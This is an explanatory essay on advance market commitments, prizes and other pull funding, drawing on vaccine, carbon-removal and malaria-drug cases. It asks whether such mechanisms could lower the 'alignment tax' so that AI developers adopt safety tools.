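# Advance market commitments and prizes for making safe technologies cheap

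## Paying for results, and why the safe option can cost more

A funder that wants a new vaccine can give a laboratory a grant. The laboratory receives the money at the start, spends it on staff and trials, and owes nothing back if the vaccine fails. Alternatively, the funder can promise to pay, say, $10 for each dose of any vaccine that passes a stated test of safety and efficacy, up to 100 million doses. If no company makes such a vaccine, the funder pays nothing, and the companies that tried lose their own money. If one succeeds, the funder pays up to $1 billion and receives the doses.

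Economists call the grant push funding, meaning money given for effort before anyone knows the result. The promise is pull funding, which a funder pledges in advance and pays only when somebody delivers a specified result. *The Case for More Pull Financing* (Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué, 2023) points out that governments, philanthropists and companies typically use push funding. So do funders of research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. For example, the Alignment Project, a global fund launched in 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), awarded over £27 million in grants to more than 60 projects in its first round. It is an open question whether pull funding could also help by making AI safety tools cheap, and most of the relevant evidence comes from other fields.

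### Prizes, commitments and contracts

The simplest kind of pull funding is the inducement prize, a fixed reward that a funder announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. The DARPA Grand Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) includes both examples in its catalogue of funding mechanisms for policymakers. A prize of this sort pays for one demonstration and doesn't require the winner to build a second machine.

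An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a future product that meets a stated specification, or to top up the price that buyers pay for it. The funder's payment depends on the quantity bought. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, compares an AMC's risk structure to that of a prize, with a longer-term commitment to purchase added. An AMC can also have the buyer pay a share of the price. The Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago group that designs such schemes, counts this as an advantage because it gives firms a reason to develop products that people will adopt.

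Five governments and the Gates Foundation backed the first advance market commitment, for pneumococcal vaccines, with $1.5 billion in 2009. Only a handful have followed. The Center for Global Development, a policy research institute, blames the large sums needed, the time it takes to design a scheme and the shortage of institutions able to run one.

One of that handful is Frontier, a $1.8 billion commitment, led by the payments company Stripe, to buy permanent carbon removal. It is called an AMC but spends most of its money through offtake agreements, which are contracts to buy a named seller's future output at an agreed price, with payment on delivery. Frontier's *Apply for offtake* describes how outside experts review an application, Frontier's staff visit the site, and the buyers then sign contracts that may run through 2040. In 2024 Frontier said its offtakes were usually worth roughly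 $10 million to $50 million.

Companies at an earlier stage can seek a prepurchase, in which buyers pay before delivery and the supplier bears less of the risk. Frontier's *Apply for innovation funds* gives a range of about $250,000 to $1.5 million and states that Frontier tolerates more risk in prepurchases than in its offtakes. If the pilot plant never works, the buyers lose their money, much as they would with a grant, so a prepurchase is closer to push funding in terms of who pays for failure.

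| Instrument | Who bears the risk of failure | Who picks the performer | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant (push) | The funder | The funder, before work starts | Approval of a proposal |
| Inducement prize | Every entrant | Nobody in advance; the contest reveals the winner | Being first or best to meet the goal |
| Advance market commitment | The supplier | Nobody in advance; any qualifying supplier may sell | Sale of each unit that meets the specification |
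| Offtake agreement | Mostly the supplier | The buyer, after checking the supplier | Delivery, at the agreed price |
| Prepurchase | Mostly the buyer | The buyer, after checking the supplier | Signature of the contract, before delivery |

The best choice among these depends on what the funder knows. If it can specify exactly what it wants but cannot tell which team will succeed, Clancy and colleagues favour open instruments such as prizes and AMCs. Innovators know things about their own costs and abilities that they cannot credibly put in a proposal, and a reward paid only on success attracts those who think they can deliver. A funder that can already identify the best team does better with a direct contract or a grant, because it need not compensate firms for the risk of losing a race and fewer teams duplicate each other's work.

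Late payment also adds to costs, because under pull funding whoever does the work has to finance it until the money arrives, and firms, start-ups and university laboratories generally pay more for capital than governments do. The extra cost compounds with every year of waiting. Clancy and colleagues warn that in some fields this could lower the overall chance of success, because the team with the best idea may not be able to afford to enter, even though those who do enter try harder. Funders can partly avoid this problem by combining push and pull funding, with grants for early exploration and a prize or AMC for turning the discovery into a finished product. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, combined push investments with purchase commitments.

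How close a technology is to market also matters, as American biofuel shows. A 2007 law required US fuel suppliers to blend rising volumes of biofuel into what they sold. The law was a mandate rather than a payment, but like an AMC it worked by assuring demand. Corn ethanol met its required volumes through 2022. Cellulosic ethanol, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants, fell so far short that the Environmental Protection Agency repeatedly had to cut the targets. Corn ethanol was a technologically close target because its makers already had a mature process and mainly needed to build capacity. Cellulosic ethanol was a distant one because it still needed invention, which assured demand did not bring about.

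Writers do not quite agree on which targets suit AMCs. Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué recommend them where the technical capacity to develop and produce a solution already exists but the commercial return is too small or too slow. Clancy and colleagues define an AMC as a fund for a product that nobody has invented yet.

### Why markets undersupply protection

Advance market commitments and prizes are needed because companies often cannot earn enough by selling protective technologies in the ordinary way. An August 2026 CGD post, which urged philanthropists to fund more pull mechanisms like these, used COVID-19 vaccines as an example. The capacity to produce three billion vaccine courses a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, but buyers paid between $6 and $40. On those figures, the social value was between 145 and nearly 1,000 times the price.

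The estimate comes from advocates of pull funding, and it will not apply to other products because it measures the value of production capacity during an emergency. Buyers of most useful things get more than they pay for, so a gap between value and price is not a fault in itself. The gap does harm when a company expects to collect so little of the value that it decides not to start a research programme or build a factory.

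There are several reasons for this. One is that much of the benefit of a protective technology goes to people who never buy it. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect the neighbours, who pay nothing for that protection, and removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed. Each potential buyer therefore has reason to wait for someone else to pay.

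Imitation is another cause. If a product is easy to copy, rivals who never bore the cost of inventing it can undercut the firm that did. Patents help, but as the Market Shaping Accelerator explains, they give the holder a temporary monopoly, which raises prices above the competitive level and shuts out many people who would benefit, especially the poorest. Patents also don't let the firm charge people who benefit from the product without buying it.

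A few governments may make up most of the market for vaccines and similar goods, and once a firm has paid for development, they can bargain the price below what it needs to recover its investment. A firm that expects this invests less, which economists call the hold-up problem. Political and social pressure has a similar effect even where no single buyer dominates, particularly in a crisis, when a high price for a life-saving product looks indecent. CGD notes that most innovations worth funding face more than one of these difficulties.

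### The safety tax

An AI company that considers a safety measure faces a comparable problem. The safety tax, which many writers call the alignment tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of choosing the safer version of an AI system. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided it into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The safer model may do worse at some tasks than the model without the safety work. The safety work also uses researchers' time, computing power and money to pay the people who rate the model's answers. Finally, it takes weeks or months during which the company could have been selling the model it already had.

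Leike also suggested converting lost performance into a common unit, the extra computation the safer model needs per use to match the original model's performance. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

*Alignment Tax*, an entry on the AI safety discussion site LessWrong, describes two extremes for the size of the tax. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Real cases will probably fall in between, according to the entry.

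Where these costs fall matters because of competition. Suppose several companies have equally capable models, and one of them makes its model safer at the expense of something its customers want. If switching is easy, many of those customers will go to a rival. Leike concluded that in a highly competitive market companies cannot afford a significant tax unless somebody enforces the same standard on all of them. A company without rivals would also have an incentive to avoid these costs, since a weaker model is worth less to its customers and each day of delay loses it sales. Many of the people a safer system would protect are not the company's customers and pay it nothing for that protection.

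According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to this tax. People can try to get developers to bear it, either by persuading them individually or by arranging for groups of them to bear it together. Researchers can also reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

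The case for using pull funding in AI safety is that it could reduce the tax. If the safe option costs no more than the unsafe one, fewer actors need to be persuaded or compelled to choose it. A company that cared little about safety, or was too hard-pressed to act on its concern, could still pick the safe version because it would give up nothing by doing so. This is attractive, especially to anyone who doubts that governments will agree on rules in time. For it to work for AI, four premises must all hold.

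1. Cost is the obstacle. Developers leave out safety measures because the measures are expensive, slow or bad for performance, and would use them otherwise. If the real trouble is that nobody knows how to make a measure work, or that a company does not believe in the danger, a lower price changes little.

2. The funder can specify the tool and test it. A call for work on pandemic preparedness is too vague to pay out on, whereas a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus is something a contract can name. Clancy and colleagues, who draw this contrast, use AI as their example of the difficulty: a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks and still be unable to say what a verifiably safe system would look like. The premise asks for less than a safe system. It asks for particular tools, with a test for each that both sides accept.

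3. The promise is credible and timely. Firms spend their own money first, so they must believe that the funder will pay years later and will not find a pretext to declare that the product fell short. For US agencies this is partly a legal matter, because appropriations rules generally limit how long they can hold money before spending it, and an AMC may need an outside body to keep the fund. The tool also has to arrive while it still fits the AI systems that developers are building.

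4. Developers adopt the tool. A funder can buy a million doses that no clinic ever injects, and it can just as well pay for software that no AI company runs. The developer has to build the tool into its own systems and keep it switched on after the payment has gone through.

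## How an advance market commitment is designed and sized

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the advance market commitment in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine* to get companies to work on vaccines for malaria and other diseases that mainly affect poor countries. Donors would top up the price of the vaccine, and in return the firm would sell it at close to the cost of production. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain that the top-up gives the firm a reason to do the research, while the price cap keeps the finished vaccine affordable.

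A working group at the Center for Global Development (CGD) turned the idea into a detailed proposal in 2005. The group wanted donors to create a market worth about $3 billion, according to a literature review, Navarro (2019), in *Research Synthesis*. Donors would guarantee a price for a fixed quantity, and the supplier would commit to a long-term price for later sales, now known as the tail price. Donors would pay only for vaccine that developing countries ordered, and an independent committee would settle disputes. Using a different method, Ernst Berndt and colleagues calculated in 2007 that a commitment would have to offer about $3.1 billion in present value to match the revenue from a typical commercial drug.

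### Why firms build too little

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) presented the first formal model of such a scheme in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. All three had advised on the design of the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, and their model supports a change their advisory group had recommended, so they were not neutral judges of it.

The model has a firm, a poor country and a donor that buys vaccine on the country's behalf. The donor first announces its terms. The firm then spends money on research and a factory, and the two sides bargain over price and quantity only after that. This order creates the hold-up problem. Once the factory is built, the firm would rather sell at a low price than leave it idle, so the donor can push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose. The firm foresees this, so it builds a smaller factory or never develops the vaccine.

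The size of the shortfall depends on bargaining power. Let c be the cost of producing a dose, κ the yearly cost of financing enough capacity to make one dose a year, and β the firm's share of the gains from trade. Let P(Q) be the most the donor would pay for the Qth dose, which falls as Q rises. If the donor owned the firm, it would add capacity until P(Q) = c + κ. An independent firm pays for all the capacity but receives only a share β of the gains, so it stops where P(Q) = c + κ/β. With equal bargaining power, β is one half and the firm invests as if capacity cost twice as much as it does, and as β approaches zero, the firm builds nothing.

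Suppose a dose costs $1 to produce and $3 in capacity, and the donor would pay $10 for the first dose and $1 less for each further 10 million doses a year. The two sides together gain the most from a factory that makes 60 million doses a year, where the last dose is worth the $4 it costs. A firm with half the bargaining power builds capacity for just 30 million, because it won't build for doses worth less than $7.

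### Tying the money to capacity

Kremer and colleagues found that promising a single supplier a fixed subsidy on each dose until a fund runs out adds no capacity. Say the fund holds $300 million and pays $5 a dose, enough for 60 million doses. The firm can collect everything in one year with a factory that makes 60 million doses a year, or in two years with a factory half that size. The bigger factory collects the subsidy sooner but doesn't increase it. If the fund earns interest at the market rate in the meantime, the firm loses nothing by waiting, so it builds the factory it would have built anyway.

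The result is zero only if that interest stays in the fund. If inflation or the scheme's rules erode the fund, the firm has some reason to hurry. Competition might help too, since rivals could race to use up the fund first. Kremer and colleagues extended the model to several suppliers and again found no extra capacity, but this depends on a bargaining rule that gives each firm a share of the fund regardless of its factory's size. They acknowledge in their introduction that intense competition could make a plain subsidy work.

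A permanent subsidy would also solve the problem, because every extra dose would earn extra money, but few donors can commit to paying one forever. The alternative is a supply commitment, in which the donor sets a target quantity and a firm that supplies one fifth of it can collect at most one fifth of the fund. A firm that builds a small factory therefore forfeits money it could otherwise have collected later. Kremer and colleagues prove that a supply commitment can produce the same capacity as the best permanent subsidy, for the same outlay and over a limited period. The pneumococcal scheme adopted this rule.

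In the invented example, the best supply commitment raises capacity from 30 million to 40 million doses a year and needs a fund of $800 million at 5% interest. The donor has to pay the subsidy on every dose, including those the firm would have supplied anyway, so it keeps the rate too low to raise capacity to 60 million. A forcing contract, which pays only if the firm supplies the full 60 million, does better. It needs a fund of $900 million, just enough to leave the firm as well off as it would be without the deal. Kremer and colleagues think the US government's deal with Pfizer for a COVID-19 vaccine, which promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses, resembled a forcing contract.

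Forcing contracts are hard to write because the donor needs to know the firm's costs. The economists advising on the pneumococcal scheme interviewed industry participants and consultants and still could not narrow the range of plausible production costs. A firm with low costs can claim high ones and keep the difference, which economists call an information rent. The donor can limit this by offering a menu of contracts, but it may have to order less than the ideal quantity from a firm whose costs really are high.

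Given this uncertainty, Kremer and colleagues would rather the donor offer too much than too little, because if manufacturers refuse, children go without a vaccine worth far more than the donor could save by offering less. In one of their calculations, a price of $3.50 a dose was better than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk that manufacturers would refuse. That percentage depends heavily on what else the donor could do with the savings. A donor who follows this reasoning also invites criticism if costs turn out to be low, because the firm's profit then looks like a gift.

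Software costs almost nothing to copy, so an AI safety tool would largely avoid the capacity problem. But buyers could still push down the price after the firm has paid for the research.

### Close and distant targets

So far the target has been technologically close, with only the factory missing. A different design can work when the target is distant, because a firm deciding whether to start a research programme compares the whole reward with the whole cost. A plain subsidy can therefore persuade the firm to begin, even though it wouldn't persuade a monopolist to expand its factory. If the research costs R and the firm expects a profit of π from ordinary sales after paying for its factory, the fund has to hold at least (R − π)/β, where β is the firm's share of the bargaining power. With research costs of $500 million and expected profits of $200 million, the shortfall is $300 million. If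 the firm has half the bargaining power, the fund has to hold $600 million, because the buyer will bargain away the other half. The factory will still be too small unless the scheme also ties money to supply.

The funder and the firm also know different things as a product matures. When a vaccine is nearly finished, the funder can learn from published clinical trials whether it works, but cannot see what the firm has learned about its production costs. Years earlier, neither side knows what production will cost, but the researchers may have a better idea than the funder of whether their approach will succeed. Kremer and colleagues show that this shared ignorance about costs can make a distant target cheaper for the funder. The funder must pay for research but avoids paying a rent to firms with secretly low costs, and either amount may be larger.

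It is also harder to specify a product that nobody has made. A firm might meet every term of a contract written ten years earlier with a vaccine that no clinic wants. In the model, the solution is a small co-payment by the country that uses the product. Without one, a firm could skip the research and offer a worthless product that meets the contract's terms. The subsidy sits in an escrow account that can pay out only when someone buys a qualifying product, so the donor and the firm would both gain by trading the worthless product and dividing the money this releases. Since the firm could collect its share without doing the research, the fund would give it no reason to do any.

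The co-payment prevents this because the country will not pay even a small sum for something useless. A donor veto would work less well because the donor would profit from waiving it. A donor with wide discretion to reject products could also use it to push down the price of a good one. The co-payment matters less for a close target, since the donor can examine the product before writing the contract. Navarro reports that the philosopher Jorn Sonderholm objected to this reliance on demand because governments might choose a medically inferior vaccine for cultural or other non-medical reasons. A co-payment shows what the buyer wants, which may differ from what would do the most good. If an AI developer were the buyer, its co-payment could show that a tool is convenient to install but not that it makes a model safer.

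### One winner or several suppliers

Kremer and Glennerster's original design concentrated the reward on a single supplier. They relied on the tail price to keep the vaccine cheap, and the contract could include penalties for interrupted supply. The sponsors of the pneumococcal scheme instead reserved some money for later entrants, because they thought competition would hold down prices in the long run and protect countries against shortages.

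For a distant target, money reserved for the second and third entrants gives the first no added reason to enter, so the total may have to be much larger. Arnesen (2025), in *A methodology to estimate the size of an advance market commitment*, adds that two successful firms may compete on price until most of the subsidy has gone to buyers, and that firms expecting this will be reluctant to start. He assumes a milder form of competition, in which each of two sellers earns about 44% of what a sole seller would, rather than half. Berndt and colleagues suggested a superiority clause, which lets a later product share the fund only if it improves on the first.

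The case for several suppliers is strongest when the product already exists and buyers mainly need capacity and a low price. But even for a new invention, relying on a single supplier is safe only if the funder can enforce a contract that keeps the price near production cost for many years. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that such contracts may be hard to design and enforce.

### How large the reward has to be

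In the hold-up model, research always succeeds once a firm has paid for it. Real programmes often fail, so a funder who wants a good chance of getting a product has to attract several attempts. The Market Shaping Accelerator has an online calculator that accounts for this. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* illustrates the calculator with a vaccine to reduce methane from cattle. The vaccine would do little or nothing for ranchers, so they have no reason to buy it. The example assumes that the funder wants a 70% chance of at least one success, that each attempt has a 3% chance of succeeding, and that each has an expected cost of $1.8 million. The expected cost is low because most attempts fail before the later stages.

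If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all n of them fail is 0.97 to the power n. The funder wants this to be at most 30%, which requires

n = ln(1 − 0.7) / ln(1 − 0.03) ≈ 39.5,

or 40 attempts (own arithmetic, as are the results in the next two paragraphs). Assume that each attempt comes from a different firm and that successful firms divide the reward equally. Somebody will collect it with a probability of just over 70%, and each of the 40 identical firms can expect one fortieth of that. An attempt is worth making if

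0.704 × X / 40 ≥ $1.8 million,

so the reward X must be about $102 million in present value. Dividing $1.8 million by the 3% chance of success would give only $60 million, which is enough for a firm that is sure of having the reward to itself.

Arnesen's paper gives the method's general formula as X = ln(1 − θ) / (θ × ln(1 − p)) × cost, where θ is the target probability and p the chance per attempt. This also yields $102 million. The calculator takes the same three inputs and returns the same two quantities, the number of attempts and the present value of the reward. A 70% chance of paying out $102 million costs the funder about $72 million in expectation, which is what 40 attempts cost the firms.

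The headline figures for the methane vaccine are much larger. The funder would pay a subsidy of about $10 on each of 92.3 million doses, or $952 million in all. Most of the increase comes from delay. Arnesen assumes eight years of development followed by ten years of subsidised sales, which start slowly. He also assumes that firms discount future money at 8.05% a year, the average cost of capital for US drug companies, while the funder discounts it at 2%. A dollar due in 15 years is worth about 31 cents to the firm and 74 cents to the funder, so the funder must promise far more than the firm would want if it were paid today.

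The commitment is $702 million because the funder can put that sum in escrow at the start and let it earn 2% a year until the payments, which total $952 million, fall due. The ratio of the two sums implies that the average payment comes about 15 years after the announcement (own arithmetic). To a firm deciding whether to begin, the $952 million is worth only about $290 million.

Delay and production costs would raise the simple $102 million reward to roughly $540 million in nominal terms. The rest of the increase comes from assumptions in Arnesen's full model that the three-input calculation leaves out. He assumes that only six firms could do the work, so each must make many attempts, and a firm gains little from a second success of its own. He also assumes a 25% chance that such a vaccine is impossible and, otherwise, a one in three chance that any given firm's approach is mistaken. Repeating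 a mistaken approach doesn't help, so the funder has to attract more attempts than the simple formula implies.

| Change to one assumption | Commitment, present value |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $702 million |
| Three capable firms instead of six | $1,281 million |
| Nine capable firms | $620 million |
| Firms discount at 12% instead of 8.05% | $1,073 million |
| Development takes four years instead of eight | $602 million |
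| Target chance of success of 50% | $447 million |
| Chance of success per attempt of 1% | $1,656 million |
| Chance of success per attempt of 5% | $437 million |

Several of these inputs are little more than informed guesses. Arnesen took the cost and success rate of an attempt from a 2014 Danish study of a poultry vaccine, and based the number of firms and the chance that the vaccine is possible on judgement and expert interviews. His paper gives the target probability as 70% in one place and two-thirds in another. The difference matters because costs rise steeply as the target approaches the 75% maximum. CGD presents the calculator as an order-of-magnitude tool, and the table supports that description.

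Arnesen estimates the benefits at $12.5 billion, assuming ranchers keep vaccinating after the subsidy ends. If they stop, the benefits fall to $4.4 billion, but the funder still pays the same amount.

### When pull costs less than push

A funder could pay for 40 attempts at $1.8 million each with $72 million in grants. Arnesen accepts that pull funding can cost three to four times as much as push funding for the same number of attempts when firms have to wait years for their reward, and that policymakers may often do better with push funding. But his model treats all firms as identical, so it leaves out pull funding's ability to sort strong candidates from weak ones.

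Sayed and Snyder (2026) study that sorting in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, a preliminary draft. In their model, each firm knows its own cost and chance of success, but the funder knows neither. If the funder offers a $2 million grant to anyone who makes an attempt, every firm with costs below $2 million accepts, however poor its prospects. If the funder instead offers $100 million for success, a firm with costs of $2 million and a 1% chance expects only $1 million and stays out, while a firm with the same costs and a 5% chance expects $5 million and enters.

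The second firm also expects to earn $3 million beyond its costs. Profit above what a firm needs to take part is called a rent. Under grants, only firms with low costs earn rents. Pull funding attracts better entrants, but firms with a good chance of success earn rents too. A firm with costs of $1 million and a 10% chance, for example, would expect a profit of $9 million.

The number of firms the funder has to attract determines which effect is larger. Sayed and Snyder prove that pure pull is cheaper than pure push when the target probability of success is low or there are many potential firms. A modest reward then attracts a few strong candidates and keeps rents small. When the target is high or there are few firms, the funder needs nearly all of them, including those that think they will probably fail. A grant that covers the highest cost attracts them all, but no finite prize will attract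 a firm that thinks it has almost no chance of winning. If only a handful of laboratories could build a particular AI safety tool and the funder wanted to be nearly certain of getting it, grants would probably be cheaper.

Pull is cheaper than push exactly when R/E[p] is at least x, where R is the grant per firm that would reach the target, E[p] is the average chance of success across all firms, and x is the expected reward per successful firm that would reach the same target. If firms' costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and their chances of success evenly between 0 and 100%, pull costs a quarter less than push for modest targets (own arithmetic). With only two firms, push becomes cheaper once the target passes about 70%, close to the 75% maximum for two such firms.

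A funder can combine grants with pull funding. Sayed and Snyder find that, outside boundary cases, the cheapest mixture always includes some pull funding. Whether it should also include grants depends on how costs vary between firms. Their comparison leaves out the delay that makes pull funding expensive in Arnesen's calculation, and it assumes that firms can finance the work themselves. It also ignores the possibility that grant recipients waste the money, which would favour pull funding.

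Sayed and Snyder also show that dividing one pot among all the winners minimises the sum that a funder must raise beforehand. In the simple methane example, each successful firm needs an expected reward of $60 million. Guaranteeing that amount separately to each of 40 firms would require the funder to have $2.4 billion ready in case they all succeeded. A shared pot of $102 million gives them the same incentive.

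## How subsidies and guaranteed orders lower a price

A funder can get the product it paid for without reducing what the product costs to make. Suppose a company without rivals sells a water filter for $10 that costs $6 to make, leaving a margin of $4. A funder that wants users to pay $7 could leave the price at $10 and pay $3 of it. It could instead cap the price at $7 or help a rival enter the market, shrinking the margin to $1. Or it could order so many filters that the company learns to make them for $3, after which the company could charge $7 and keep its $4 margin.

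Users notice no difference between a top-up, a thinner margin and a lower production cost until the funding stops. Without the top-up, the price goes back to $10. A price cut that comes from a thinner margin lasts only as long as somebody enforces the cap or the rival stays in business. The lower production cost remains, because the company still knows how to make the filter for $3.

Even then, users may not get the whole saving. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist passes on half of any fall in its costs, so a $3 saving would lower the filter's price from $10 to $8.50. A top-up of $3 per filter affects a monopolist's price in the same way if there is no price cap, so users pay only $1.50 less and the company keeps the rest. This is one reason to combine a top-up with a price cap, as the pneumococcal vaccine commitment did.

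### Scale and learning

Large orders can lower production costs through economies of scale or through learning by doing. Economies of scale come from spreading fixed costs over more units. A machine that costs $2 million a year adds $20 to each unit when the factory makes 100,000 a year, and $2 when it makes a million. That saving disappears if the funder stops ordering and no other buyer replaces it. Learning by doing lowers costs as workers gain experience and make fewer mistakes, and as engineers find steps they can leave out. Much of this saving remains when orders fall, because the factory can keep using the improved methods.

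The usual model of learning relates unit cost to cumulative output, meaning all the units that an industry has ever made:

C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

C₀ is the unit cost at cumulative output Q₀, C is the unit cost at cumulative output Q, and b sets how fast costs fall. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output doubles about 6.6 times as it grows from 10,000 to 1 million units. Over that growth, a unit cost of $1,000 would fall to about $500 at a learning rate of 10%, and to about $230 at 20%.

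An order of a given size therefore lowers the cost of a young product much more than that of an established one. At a 20% learning rate, an order for 200,000 units would cut the unit cost from $1,000 to about $375 if the industry had made only 10,000 before. If it had already made 800,000, the same order would cut the cost by about 7%.

Those figures depend on the assumption that making more units causes the cost to fall, which a chart of past output and cost cannot establish. For example, cumulative output might grow by 40% a year because incomes are rising, while the unit cost falls by 10% a year because another industry has found a cheaper material. Cumulative output would then double roughly every two years, and the data would fit a learning curve with a rate of almost 20%, even though nobody had learned anything from making the product.

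Causation can also run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more. And analysts often have data on prices rather than costs, so they can mistake a price war that squeezes margins for learning. To credit a funder's purchases with a fall in cost, one needs some idea of what the cost would have been without them. The same problem applies to Frontier's carbon-removal prices.

### The malaria medicines facility

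The Affordable Medicines Facility-malaria (AMFm) mainly used a top-up. By the early 2000s, malaria parasites in much of Africa had become resistant to chloroquine, the cheap standard drug. Artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs) still worked. They combine an artemisinin compound with a second drug, so a parasite resistant to one will probably die from the other. Shops in some countries also sold artemisinin drugs on their own, which made it easier for resistance to develop.

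ACTs cost far more than the older drugs, and many Africans bought their malaria medicine from shops that had little reason to stock something their customers could not afford. In 2004, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine proposed that donors subsidise ACTs at the factory gate (Talisuna, Adibaku and colleagues, 2012, *The affordable medicines facility-malaria*). The drugs would then reach patients through the same shops that sold the older ones.

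The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which finances health programmes in poorer countries, ran the pilot. Negotiators first agreed maximum prices with the manufacturers. When an approved importer placed an order, the Global Fund paid the manufacturer most of the bill. It aimed to pay 95%, but the actual share varied with the formulation and pack size, according to *What happened to anti-malarial markets after the Affordable Medicines Facility-malaria pilot?* (Akulayi, Alum and colleagues, 2017). *The Affordable Medicines Facility-malaria (AMFm)*, a study of the scheme's reach into remote areas, reports that importers paid between half a cent and 22 cents for a course of treatment. Wholesalers and shopkeepers then added their own markups. The packs carried a green leaf logo, and the programme also paid for advertising, training for sellers and publicity for recommended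 retail prices.

The first subsidised drugs reached Ghana in August 2010. An independent team surveyed public and private sellers across each country before the scheme and again 6 to 15 months after the drugs arrived. *Effect of the Affordable Medicines Facility--malaria (AMFm)* (Tougher, Ye and colleagues, 2012), published in *The Lancet*, reports the results. The country figures below come from *Independent Evaluation (IE) of Phase 1 of the Affordable Medicines Facility*, a set of slides by two of the evaluators (Tougher and Hanson, 2012). They cover ACTs that met the Global Fund's quality standard. Prices are medians in US dollars for an adult course at private, for-profit sellers.

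| Pilot | Price before and after | Private sellers with ACTs in stock, before and after | Change in ACTs' market share, all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | $3.42 to $1.13 | 25% to 83% | +40 points |
| Kenya | $2.63 to $0.58 | 21% to 60% | +31 points |
| Madagascar | $0.14 to $0.60 | 8% to 9% | +9 points |
| Niger | $2.47 to $1.19 | 6% to 14% | −9 points |
| Nigeria | $4.47 to $1.48 | 27% to 53% | +18 points |
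| Tanzania (mainland) | $5.28 to $0.94 | 11% to 66% | +16 points |
| Uganda | $2.79 to $1.96 | 11% to 66% | +17 points |
| Zanzibar | $5.99 to $1.17 | 9% to 80% | +48 points |

The Zanzibar market share is higher than anything in the *Lancet* abstract, where the largest gain is 40 points. Elsewhere the two sources agree.

Madagascar and Niger did badly partly because importers ordered very little and neither country had a sustained advertising campaign. Madagascar's campaign ended after a month because the law banned advertising medicines to consumers. Many sellers were general stores or, in Niger, travelling vendors, who had no permission to stock ACTs. Madagascar was also still suffering from the effects of a 2009 coup. Its low starting price probably reflects a subsidised children's ACT that had been on sale nationally since 2008.

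The full evaluation report, Unitaid's *Mid term evaluation Affordable medicines for malaria facility AMFm Phase 1*, compares these results with benchmarks the Global Fund commissioned. Five of the eight pilots clearly met the benchmark of a 20-percentage-point rise in availability. Five brought the price below three times that of the most popular alternative, and Nigeria and Uganda narrowly missed. Four clearly gained at least 10 percentage points of market share.

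There were no comparison countries, so the evaluators examined other explanations case by case and found none big enough to account for such fast changes in private shops. Their conclusion is convincing for price, since the subsidy covered nearly the whole factory price and shop prices fell within months. The table may understate the effect in Kenya, because 1.6 million subsidised courses arrived there before the first survey ended. The market-share results are less certain, because the surveys in mainland Tanzania, Uganda and Madagascar were too small to detect a 10-point change reliably.

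Donor spending, which Talisuna and colleagues put at about $300 million over the pilot, was the main reason patients paid less. A low factory-gate price also didn't guarantee a low retail price. Patients in Uganda paid $1.96, about nine times the highest price any importer paid. Shopkeepers' median markup on subsidised ACTs was 133% in Uganda and 50% in Ghana and Kenya.

The top-up was also open-ended, and the Global Fund began to ration it in the second half of 2011. It approved only 24% of the orders from private importers in Nigeria and 27% in Ghana. People the evaluators interviewed in Nigeria worried that the delays were putting pressure on prices, especially outside the main cities.

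### Who received the drugs

In October 2012 the charity Oxfam called for the scheme to end. It argued in *Salt, Sugar, and Malaria Pills* that the subsidy encouraged shops to sell medicine without a diagnosis and that nobody had shown it was reaching the poor. In *Put an end to risky malaria program*, it urged the Global Fund's board to invest in community health workers instead. Wafula and Garmaise (2012) reported in *The AMFM Endangers Public Health, Oxfam Says* that the Global Fund called the claims "untrue".

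The evaluation could not settle this dispute. Its survey teams had visited sellers, and no household data were yet available on who had taken the drugs. It also did not cover whether the buyers had malaria. Most sellers couldn't have known, because only 4% of private sellers in Ghana and Nigeria had any kind of malaria test at the end of the pilot. The highest share was 32%, in Zanzibar.

A randomised trial in Kenya gives better evidence on diagnosis. Cohen, Dupas and Schaner (2015), in *Price Subsidies, Diagnostic Tests, and Targeting of Malaria Treatment*, found that a subsidy as large as the one donors were considering greatly increased access to ACTs, but nearly half of the subsidised pills went to people without malaria. Among patients over five who tested negative, 49% still bought the drug, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.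 J-PAL suggests slightly reducing the drug subsidy and spending some of the money on tests, but concludes that the neediest patients would still need a large subsidy.

Oxfam's complaint about diagnosis therefore holds up well. Its complaint about access for the poor is weaker, because Akulayi and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that malaria drug subsidies tended to improve access across income groups and in both towns and the countryside.

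### After the pilot

Talisuna and colleagues, several of whom worked for malaria programmes in the pilot countries, wanted donors to expand the scheme. In November 2012 the Global Fund's board instead decided to merge it into the fund's ordinary grants to countries. Six countries kept a subsidy for private sellers, but each chose its own rate. Kenya soon cut its subsidy to 70% and Nigeria to 85%, while Madagascar stayed at 95%.

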